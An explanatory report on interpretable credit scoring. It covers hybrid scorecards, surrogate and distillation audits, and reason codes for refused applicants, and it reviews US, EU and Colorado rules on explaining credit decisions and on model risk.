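*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, from August 2026, keeps the scorecard and adds boosted trees. A thin file is a credit record with little or no borrowing history. The researchers built a WoE scorecard that gives each person a probability p. They subtracted p from the actual outcome, 1 or 0, and trained boosted trees to predict the difference. If r is the trees' prediction, the combined probability is

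p + α × r, with α = 0.2 + 0.6 × 4p(1 − p)

The weight α is largest when p is 0.5, where the scorecard's prediction is least certain. The values 0.2 and 0.6 worked best on the East African data. A final step rescales the combined probabilities to match observed rates.

The researchers knew of no public African data on loan defaults with enough detail about borrowers' backgrounds for a fairness audit, so they used a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to predict who had a bank account. The results are evidence of how the method behaves on such records, but not of how well it predicts default. The Taiwanese credit card data do record defaults.

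| Model | Taiwan: AUROC | Brier score | East Africa: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.719 | 0.207 | 0.854 | 0.158 |
| Scorecard, rescaled | | | 0.854 | 0.088 |
| Boosted trees | 0.775 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.143 |
| Scorecard plus correction, rescaled | 0.776 | 0.136 | 0.869 | 0.085 |

The correction closed the whole AUROC gap in Taiwan and most of it in East Africa, but it accounts for little of the improvement in Brier score. The researchers had given extra weight to the rarer outcome in training, which inflated the scorecard's probabilities, and rescaling them was enough to remove most of the resulting error.

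Among the 1,559 test respondents the researchers classed as thin-file, the AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.840, but boosted trees alone reached 0.856. Only about 37 of these people had a bank account, so the margins of error overlap widely.

To measure how much of a prediction stays readable, the researchers used the ratio

p / (p + size of the correction)

A prediction counted as fully interpretable if the ratio was at least 0.9 and as driven by machine learning if it was below 0.7. In Taiwan, only 6.3 per cent of predictions were fully interpretable and 65.1 per cent were driven by machine learning. In East Africa, the shares were 6.4 and 59.4 per cent. The average ratio there was 0.70. At that ratio, the correction is about 40 per cent as large as the scorecard's probability.

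The ratio depends on which outcome the model predicts, a serious flaw that the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the scorecard gives an applicant a 10 per cent chance of default and the trees predict a difference of −0.12. The weight is 0.416, the correction is −0.05 and the ratio is 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67, so the prediction counts as driven by machine learning. If the same model predicted repayment, the scorecard's probability would be 0.90, the correction +0.05 and the ratio 0.95, and the prediction would count as fully interpretable.

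The flaw also affects the fairness results. Machine learning drove the predictions for 66 per cent of rural respondents, compared with 48 per cent of urban ones, and for 68 per cent of people with at most primary education, compared with 36 per cent of the rest. There was no gap between men and women. Groups with few account holders tend to have a low p, which by itself lowers the ratio. The gaps are therefore not evidence that the correction was larger for those groups.

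An auditor can check the scorecard's points and see how far each correction moved a score, but the trees behind the correction are no easier to read than any other trees. Capping the correction would give a firmer guarantee. If it could never exceed 10 points, the scorecard alone would determine the outcome of every application whose points were more than 10 away from the cut-off.

### A scorecard fitted as a surrogate

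With a surrogate, the learned model makes all the decisions and the scorecard only describes it. The developer scores a set of records with the model and converts the results to log odds. The developer then cuts the features into bins and chooses the points that bring the scorecard's totals as close as possible to the model's log odds, usually by least squares. Finally, the developer measures fidelity on records not used in the fit.

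Fitting a surrogate scorecard to the model's outputs instead of to defaults has several advantages. Outputs are less noisy, which is why regressions on the full model's probabilities did best in the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov. Refused applicants have scores but no repayment record, so the surrogate can cover them too. It can also reproduce the model's mistakes. For example, Wang and Gupta's unconstrained model rated some people with long arrears as safer than people with shorter arrears. A scorecard fitted to defaults with monotone bins would hide that error. An auditor should not force a surrogate's bins to be monotone, because that would hide such errors too.

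Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, automated the choice of bins for motor insurance. Their program sets every policyholder's age, say, to 30 and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for every other age. The resulting curve is the feature's partial dependence. Dynamic programming groups neighbouring values with similar averages, and the program chooses the number of groups k that minimises

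weighted squared error of the grouped curve + λ log k

The program drops any feature with only one group. It then groups the combinations of values for pairs of the remaining features that interact strongly in the model, using the same method. Finally, it fits a regression to all the groups. *SAFE ML* (2019) and *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) also take bins from a more complex model.

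Henckaerts and colleagues measured fidelity by R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the simpler model reproduces. Across six data sets, R² ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 and averaged 0.90, compared with 0.75 for a linear surrogate and 0.78 for a small decision tree. However, they fitted the final regression to actual claims, not to the model's predictions. This suits an insurer who wants to replace the model with a table, but an auditor needs a regression fitted to the model's predictions, because one fitted to claims can correct the errors the auditor is looking for.

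### Audits by distillation

Training a simple model on a complex model's outputs is also called distillation. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used it in *Distill-and-Compare* to audit scoring models they could not query, using only a set of records with the scores and the eventual outcomes. They fitted one additive model to the scores and another of the same kind to the outcomes, then took the difference between the two curves for each feature. Where the score curve is higher, the audited model assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

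They first tested the method on scores where they could check the result. A published formula for finding weapons in New York police stops gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The surrogate recovered these points and gave zero to every other feature. The Chicago police had released 16 features and said that their risk score used eight of them. The surrogate assigned importance only to those eight. The other eight, which included race and sex, were used by the outcome model, so they contained predictive information that the police had left out of the score.

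The audit of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, was less conclusive. The score and outcome curves agreed for the number of earlier offences. The scores were higher for African Americans, and lower for white people, than the outcomes supported. But no surrogate, not even a random forest, came closer than about 2 points to the score on its ten-point scale. The errors of the two additive models were also correlated (0.10 to 0.13), which suggests that the score uses predictive features the auditors lacked.

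A surrogate can attribute a model's predictions to the wrong feature if it lacks a feature the model uses. Suppose a lender's model uses only the age of the oldest credit card and predicts default rates of 8.8 per cent for recent cards and 5.2 per cent for old ones. In the earlier invented portfolio, 80 per cent of borrowers under 35 have a recent card, compared with 20 per cent of older borrowers. An auditor who knows borrowers' ages but not their cards will find average predicted rates of 8.1 per cent for the younger group and 5.9 per cent for the older group, and may conclude that the model uses borrowers' ages.

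Tan and colleagues also audited Lending Club's ratings of loans made from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage raised default risk more in 2007 and 2008 than afterwards, but the ratings reflected this only weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its model slowly. Only people who received loans have loan outcomes, so this kind of comparison cannot show a model's errors on rejected applicants.

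### How 95 per cent agreement can mislead

Suppose a model refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants and a surrogate makes the same decision in 95 per cent of cases. The two then disagree on 500 applicants, and the effect of those disagreements depends on which applicants those are.

| Where the 500 mismatches fall | Refused applicants whom the surrogate would accept | Share of all refused |
|---|---|---|
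| All among approved applicants | 0 | 0% |
| Half among approved, half among refused | 250 | 12.5% |
| All among refused applicants | 500 | 25% |

If the lender takes its reasons for refusal from the surrogate, in the worst case a quarter of refused applicants get reasons from a scorecard that would have accepted them. Even a useless surrogate that accepted everyone would agree with the model 80 per cent of the time.

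The lender can identify these people because it has both decisions for each applicant. Cases where the model and the surrogate both refuse someone, but for different reasons, are harder to notice. A mismatch in decisions can also be minor. With a cut-off of 500, a model score of 499 and a surrogate score of 501 lead to different decisions but may be made up of almost the same points.

### The case for interpretable models from the start

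Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates to explain black-box models. If a surrogate matched the model perfectly, the lender could use the surrogate instead. If the surrogate is right 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and people cannot trust any particular one. The lender also has to check two models for faults instead of one.

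Rudin adds that even an accurate imitation may use different features than the original model. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

The argument would be weaker if interpretable models predicted much worse. Rudin considers it a myth that they must, at least for structured data with meaningful features. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) makes the same point about the HELOC data. That paper does not settle the question for every lender, since the best learned models beat plain logistic regression by 0.05 in the benchmark of 14 loan data sets. A lender would have to compare its learned model with a well-built additive model on its own records,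 and Rudin's case is strong if the gap is small.

Oh (*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, 2024) replies that science often advances through useful simplifications. An approximate explanation can justify a belief if researchers state its limits and test it against evidence. Oh restricts this defence to scientific models that researchers can access and use to learn about the world. A surrogate might suggest a plausible hypothesis about why people default for researchers to test. But a refused applicant wants to know what the lender's model did, and a hypothesis about defaults does not explain that.

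An explanation's plausibility is also poor evidence of its accuracy. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models.

A more practical reply is that auditors rarely choose the model. They may have to examine a system that a lender already uses or a vendor keeps secret, and a surrogate may then be the best tool available. This reply does not apply to a lender building a new system, which can choose its model.

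### Tests for a surrogate

A surrogate's fidelity to the model matters most near the cut-off, where small errors change decisions. Suppose the model's scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and the surrogate's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. The surrogate's R² is then 0.91. It will almost never accept an applicant whom the model scores 50 points below the cut-off, but it will accept about a quarter of those 10 points below. The developer should therefore report agreement separately for refused applicants and for people close to the cut-off.

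Agreement can also differ between groups. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, and the model approves 82.5 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B. The surrogate accepts 300 members of B whom the model refuses. In A, the two disagree on 200 applicants, half in each direction. Agreement is 95 per cent overall, 97.5 per cent in A and 85 per cent in B. The surrogate approves 85 per cent of B, so an auditor who looked only at the surrogate would think the lender slightly favoured B.

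*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves the general rule that the surrogate's approval gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, counting wrong approvals as +1 and wrong refusals as −1. Here that difference is 15 percentage points. In the paper's tests on four data sets, covering income, law students, intensive care and reoffending, fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21 per cent below the average. Giving groups more balanced weight when fitting the surrogate reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

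A surrogate should also produce similar reasons when the developer searches for the cut points again and refits it on a new sample. Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards, which are not surrogates, rank borrowers almost equally well, but a borrower using 55 per cent of a credit limit loses 12 points in one and none in the other. If two surrogates differed like this, utilisation might be a reason for refusal under one but not the other. In the East African study, the five most important features in the correction stayed the same in 74 per cent of resamples. This is a weaker test than refitting, because the researchers resampled the people without retraining the trees.

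The last check is for missed interactions, which a high R² does not rule out. Suppose a model has learned the default rates in the file-age portfolio exactly. Its average prediction is 12 per cent for both young and old files, so the partial dependence is flat. The program of Henckaerts and colleagues would drop file age and miss the interaction, because it looks for pairs only among the features it keeps. A surrogate based on utilisation alone would predict 6 and 18 per cent, and its R² would still be 0.90.

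The developer can find the omission in the surrogate's errors. In the portfolio, the model's predictions differ from the surrogate's by 2 percentage points in every cell:

| | Old file | Young file |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | −2 | +2 |
| High utilisation | +2 | −2 |

The errors average zero in each row and column, so checking one feature at a time would find nothing, and the developer has to examine pairs. Training boosted trees to predict the errors also checks larger combinations. If the trees predict the errors on new records, the surrogate has missed a pattern. Failure doesn't rule out a pattern, because trees choose one split at a time and can overlook features that matter only together.

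## What must a lender tell an applicant who is refused?

A lender must give a refused applicant a short explanation, whatever model it uses. US law mainly requires the lender to say which factors lowered the applicant's score. In the EU, applicants' rights come largely from data protection law, which requires the lender or credit bureau to explain how it used the applicant's data.

### Specific reasons under US law

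The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fills in the details through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, the adverse action notice must either state specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Applicants then have 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender cannot simply write that someone failed to reach a qualifying score. (Lenders with no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give all this orally, and larger businesses that apply for credit have weaker rights.)

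The CFPB's official interpretations, *Comment for 1002.9*, contain the rules that matter most for scoring models. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. If a lender uses both a score and a human assessment, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score led to neither approval nor refusal and a member of staff then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

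A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The applicant learns which feature mattered, but not how many points they lost for it or which value would have scored higher.

If a lender has enough information to decide without a missing item, it is not allowed to give missing information as the reason for refusal. So if a scorecard deducts points for a blank income field, and this is one of the main causes of a low score, the lender must find other accurate wording or ask for the income before deciding.

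A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Listing those factors explains the bureau's score but does not satisfy the duty to explain the lender's decision, because the lender may have combined the score with income, debts or other evidence of its own.

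### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders who base decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if their model is too opaque for them to identify any. In a footnote, it warns that explanations fitted after the fact are approximations, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy.

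Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of standard reasons for refusing credit, such as "credit application incomplete". In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the CFPB took the position that a lender may not choose the closest reason on the list if it is inaccurate or too vague.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The circulars only interpreted duties that remain in Regulation B and its official interpretations. Lenders no longer have the bureau's published view that complexity is no excuse, but they must still describe accurately the factors they scored. A lender that takes its reasons from a surrogate scorecard therefore runs a legal risk whenever the surrogate and the model refuse someone for different reasons.

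### From points to reason codes

Lenders usually state each reason as a reason code, a short standard phrase attached to a feature. With a scorecard, the lender subtracts the applicant's points for each feature from a comparison value. It then ranks the features by shortfall and reports the top few.

The result depends on which average the applicant's points are compared with. The official interpretations describe two: the average for all applicants and the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In an invented scorecard, an applicant earns 10 points for feature A and 5 for feature B.

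| Comparison | Points for A | Shortfall on A | Points for B | Shortfall on B | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 | A |
| Average of all applicants | 15 | 5 | 20 | 15 | B |
| Average just above the pass mark | 14 | 4 | 8 | 3 | A |

Measuring shortfalls from the maximum favours features with a wide range of points. The average for A is 15 points and hardly anyone earns 40, so a large shortfall on A is normal and says little about this applicant, whereas most people do well on B and this applicant does not. Comparison with the maximum is also not one of the two methods in the official interpretations. A lender may use another method only if its results are substantially similar to those of one of the two, and here the maximum gives a different result from the average of all applicants.

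The two approved comparisons also rank A and B differently. People just above the pass mark tend to be weak on B too, so B barely distinguishes the applicant from them. A lender can therefore comply with the regulation by naming either A or B first.

Averages also change with the people who apply. A marketing campaign might bring in many applicants with few points for B, so that the average for B falls below 10 while the average for A stays at 15. A would then become the leading reason even in a comparison with all applicants, although neither the points table nor the refused person's record had changed.

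With only two features, the lender would probably list both, and the order would matter little. But if a scorecard has twelve features and the lender reports four reasons, changing the comparison can remove a feature from the notice.

### Reasons from boosted trees

Boosted trees have no points to subtract, so Sudjianto and Burakov use baseline Shapley values instead. The lender picks a real applicant who narrowly passed as a reference, then replaces the reference's features with the refused applicant's, one block of features at a time. It records how much each replacement changes the predicted log odds of default and averages each block's changes over all orders of replacement. These averages are the blocks' contributions, and they add up to the difference in predicted log odds between the two applicants. The lender repeats this for many references and averages the results. With six blocks,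 each reference requires 64 evaluations of the model.

Suppose a model has learned the exact default rates in the earlier portfolio of utilisation and file age. The reference has low utilisation and an old file, with a default risk of 4 per cent. The refused applicant has high utilisation and a young file, with a risk of 16 per cent.

| Order of replacement | Path of predicted risk | Contribution of utilisation | Contribution of file age |
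|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 4%, 20%, 16% | +1.79 | −0.27 |
| File age first | 4%, 8%, 16% | +0.78 | +0.74 |
| Average | | +1.29 | +0.23 |

The applicant's young file counts as a reason for refusal, with a contribution of +0.23, but an older file would have raised their predicted risk to 20 per cent, because their utilisation is high. The contribution correctly divides the difference between two people's scores, but an applicant could easily mistake it for advice.

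This conflict cannot arise in an ordinary scorecard, because replacing a feature changes the score by the same number of points whatever order the features are replaced in. That difference in points is the feature's Shapley contribution. Averaged over applicants who narrowly passed, it equals the refused applicant's shortfall against them on that feature. One of the regulation's own methods uses the same shortfall, so the two methods are identical on a scorecard.

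Sudjianto and Burakov then tested how much the choice of references matters. They selected two sets of 50 references from applicants who had narrowly passed. One set was chosen at random, and the other contained the applicants whom the model's trees most often placed in the same final groups as the refused applicant. The table shows one case, with contributions in log odds of default.

| | Refused applicant | Random references | Similar references |
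|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| With an account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% | 100% |
| With an account 90 or more days late | Yes | | 40% |
| Age of oldest account, months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Contribution of late payments | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

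Compared with the random references, the applicant stands out for late payments and has ordinary utilisation. The similar references have all paid late too, so the late payments explain less and the applicant's heavier use of credit becomes the leading reason. The late-payment contribution of 1.87 can exceed the total gap because other blocks count in the applicant's favour. Both explanations describe the same model and the same record. Both blocks count against the applicant in the simulation, where the true conditional WoE is 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for revolving credit.

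Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the shift was unusually large, but the leading reason often changed for other applicants too. With the second set of references, 32 per cent of the declined applicants had a different leading block. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula, while keeping the references fixed, changed the leading block for only about 7 per cent. So for a lender with a fairly accurate model, the comparison group can affect the notices more than the model's errors do.

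Someone who monitors only the totals would miss most of this, because many individual changes cancelled out. Late payments were the main reason for 57 per cent of declined applicants with random references and 51 per cent with similar ones, while revolving credit rose from 26 to 33 per cent. A lender should therefore choose its comparison group in advance, record why, and use it for everyone. It also cannot assume that selecting similar references is "substantially similar" to the regulation's method of averaging over people near the pass mark, because the two methods give different reasons for a third of applicants.

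The file-age row shows a weakness in the law, which does not require a lender to say whether a high or a low value of a factor counted against the applicant. This applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, and the simulated risk formula treats old files as riskier at high utilisation. File age ranks second among the reasons when the references are random, so a notice could truthfully list "length of credit history". Almost anyone reading it would conclude that the history was too short.

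The blocks can also be too broad for a notice. "Revolving credit" covers the applicant's balance, limit and utilisation. The applicant owes about twice as much as the similar references on about the same limit, which points to utilisation. But the block's contribution does not show how much each of the three affected the score, so the lender still has to find wording specific enough for Regulation B.

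### Regulation B without the effects test

An adverse action notice helps the applicant who receives it, but it does not show whether a model refuses one group far more often than another. Until 2026, Regulation B addressed such differences through the effects test, its version of disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with less disparate impact.

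The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's procedural review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). According to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the rule leaves adverse action notices unchanged, but it also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

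Under the new official interpretation, a neutral feature that acts as a proxy for a protected trait is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people because of that trait. This is the main change for scoring models. Comparing default rates within groups can expose such a proxy, but it cannot establish intention.

In Alcarva's results from a European lender, a neural network trained to reduce group disparities was more accurate than a plain logistic regression and produced smaller disparities. Under the old effects test, a plaintiff could have used a network like this as evidence that a lender had a less disparate way to meet the same business need. Under the new regulation, the comparison matters only if it helps to prove intent.

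The legal dispute is over the words "on the basis of" in the Act's ban on discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's guide, sets out the bureau's argument that these words do not refer to effects and that the earlier reading relied on legislative history. The bureau also fears that liability for effects would push lenders to balance race in ways the Constitution forbids. The NCLC replies that Congress modelled the ban on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already recognised the effects test, and that fifty years of consistent interpretation followed. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but that statute has its own wording, so the decision does not settle the question for credit.

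Opponents have challenged the rule in two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, asking the court to set the rule aside, but did not ask for it to be suspended in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The NCLC represents these plaintiffs, so its account of the rule comes from one side of the dispute. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the litigation as ongoing.

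Lenders still need to measure disparities while they wait. Greenberg Traurig points out that states including New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws, and that courts and state agencies have interpreted these laws to allow disparate-impact claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this the day the federal rule appeared. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other loans tied to homes. Private plaintiffs can also argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and judges do not have to defer to the bureau's interpretation.

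### Who made the decision? The SCHUFA ruling

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

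A credit bureau might have avoided both articles by arguing that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The bank could then say that it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score, so a refused applicant might get no useful explanation from either.

After a lender turned her down, a woman asked the credit bureau SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA gave her general information but kept the weights secret. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The bureau then has the duties that come with such a decision.

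Whether a lender draws strongly on a score is a question of fact. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. A lender that combines a bureau score with income, existing debts and its own repayment records is harder to classify. It could test its reliance on the score by giving each refused applicant an average bureau score and changing nothing else. If most refusals became approvals, the lender would struggle to describe the score as a minor input.

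### What counts as an explanation? Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The 2023 ruling left open how much the person may learn. That question reached the court in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused the contract to a customer in Austria because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, but it was unclear what the company had to provide.

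The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the explanation must let the person understand the automated decision and challenge it. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the standard as explaining the procedure and principles rather than disclosing the algorithm. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not use it. A bare list of reason codes might not be enough either, since it omits how the company used the data to reach the result.

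The court suggested telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A points table makes this easy. For example, an applicant who uses 65 per cent of a credit limit, has been 30 to 59 days late once and earns 2,500 a month might miss the pass mark on Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard by 20 points.

| Single change | Points gained | New decision |
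|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 25% | 31 | Approve |
| No past delay of 30 to 59 days | 22 | Approve |
| Income above 10,000 | 8 | Refuse |

The applicant can check each line by subtraction. With boosted trees, the lender must rerun the model for every change and alter linked fields together, since utilisation cannot fall while both the balance and the limit stay the same. The portfolio example also shows that these answers can contradict reason codes. File age was a reason for refusal there, yet an older file would have raised the predicted risk.

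Several changes can each reverse a decision, so this kind of explanation, like a list of reason codes, is not unique, and the lender has to choose which changes to report. An applicant can try to lower their utilisation but cannot undo a late payment. Yet a list limited to achievable changes could leave out a late payment that contributed much to the refusal. A fair lender would report both, without claiming that changing the record makes repayment more likely.

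Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes an Austrian provision under which people generally had no right of access if answering would endanger a business secret. The CJEU did not accept this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which privately weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. The ruling does not oblige bureaus to publish their formulas, so SCHUFA went further than required when it published its points.

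### New credit rules in the EU and Germany

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) adds rights specific to loans. EU countries had to apply it from 20 November 2026, and it covers most consumer credit up to €100,000. Under Article 18, a lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If the credit assessment used automated processing, the lender must say so and tell the consumer about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. If the consumer asks, the lender must also clearly explain the assessment, including its logic and risks, let the consumer give their view, and review the decision.

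These rights are broader than those in Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. They apply when an assessment *involves* automated processing, so a bank cannot avoid them by having a clerk approve the scorecard's recommendation. Applicants still have to ask for much of the explanation. This can also happen in the US, where a notice may offer the reasons on request instead of stating them.

In Germany, a government bill of February 2024 proposed adding section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act to govern scoring after the SCHUFA ruling. The bill would have barred the use of certain data in scores, including addresses, social network data and payments into and out of bank accounts. On request, the scoring company would have had to disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones and how informative the score was. Lenders' duties depend on the law now in force,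 not on this draft.

The bill's last requirement, to explain how informative a score is, is the hardest to meet with a points table such as SCHUFA's, because the table contains no default rates. A bureau would need to add the default rate at that score and, ideally, its margin of error.

### Colorado's duty to show the data

Colorado has taken a different approach, centered on the applicant's data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must clearly disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies.

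This duty helps applicants find errors in the lender's data, which reason codes barely help with. If a notice lists "late payments", an applicant who remembers one cannot see that the lender has recorded three. The burden on lenders and the value to customers will depend on the number of inputs. An applicant can check the six features of Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard in a few minutes, but a list like the roughly 250 data points behind the old SCHUFA scores would take far longer, and the applicant might miss the one entry that mattered.

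### Which duties a points table meets

A points table helps with several of these duties, but it rarely meets one without further information.

| Duty | Does the table meet it? | What else the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the principal reasons (US) | Partly | The average points of a comparison group |
| Name only factors actually scored (US) | Yes, if the table makes the whole decision | A record of any other rules, such as automatic refusals |
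| Explain how it used the person's data (EU) | Partly | The person's data and a plain account of the procedure |
| Show which changes would alter the result (one way to explain in the EU) | Yes, once the person knows their data and the pass mark | |
| Show the data and correct errors (Colorado) | No | The stored record and a correction procedure |
| Provide a human review (EU) | No | Staff with the power to change the decision |
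| Avoid unjustified group disparities (some US states, housing loans) | No | Approval and repayment rates by group |

A simple table may help least with human review, because a reviewer who adds up the same points will get the same total. To reach a different decision, the reviewer must be free to question an entry in the record or to consider facts the table leaves out, such as savings or the reason for a missed payment.

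## What do bank supervisors and the EU AI Act ask of a scorecard?

Bank supervisors and the EU AI Act address the whole scoring model rather than individual refusals. US supervisors worry mainly that a bad model will lose the bank money. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is meant to protect the people being scored. A scorecard can satisfy either the supervisors or the Act and still fall short under the other.

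### How a bank validates a scorecard

Model validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and where it fails. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It also recommends "effective challenge" throughout a model's life, which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. The table applies these ideas to the hand-built scorecard of Poretschkin and Naeven.

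| Element | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Do the design, data and assumptions make sense? | A second delay of 60 to 89 days costs no further points |
| Outcomes analysis | Did borrowers default as often as predicted? | Predicted and actual default rates in each range of scores |
| Ongoing monitoring | Does the model still work as borrowers and products change? | Inflation lifts borrowers into higher income bins |
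| Effective challenge | Can a critic get the model changed? | A reviewer objects to the points for leaving income blank |

Suppose the scorecard predicts that 5 per cent of the 1,000 borrowers in one range of scores will default, and 68 do. If the true default rate is 5 per cent and defaults are independent, 68 or more would default by chance less than one time in a hundred. If the range held only 100 borrowers and 7 defaulted, the observed rate would be slightly higher than 68 in 1,000, but 7 or more would default by chance almost one time in four.

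The right response depends on where the extra defaults are. If the odds of default have risen by the same factor everywhere, the ranking is still sound, and the bank can restore the old link between score and risk by taking 9 points off every score. If the extra defaults are in one utilisation bin, the bank needs to re-estimate that row of the scorecard.

A bank that counts defaults over two years must wait two years for a complete outcomes analysis of its first borrowers, so in the meantime it has to watch early arrears and shifts between bins. The analysis also leaves out refused applicants, so a scorecard that rejects many creditworthy people can still look accurate. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, which gives a bank little reason to look for these people unless refusing them means losing profitable business.

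### The US guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. This guidance on model risk management replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

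The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces content such as text, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. SR 26-2 therefore covers boosted trees that only estimate a probability of default.

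It is less obvious that the guidance covers a points table. It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. Calculating an applicant's score is simple arithmetic, but the points come from a logistic regression on past defaults. A bank that left its scorecard off its list of models because it only adds whole numbers would be ignoring that regression. However, the word "complex" is new, and the bank could cite it to defend leaving the scorecard out.

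How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. Materiality depends on what the model is for and how much business relies on it. A scorecard with six features is simple, but if a large bank uses it to decide every credit card application, it is highly material and deserves thorough validation.

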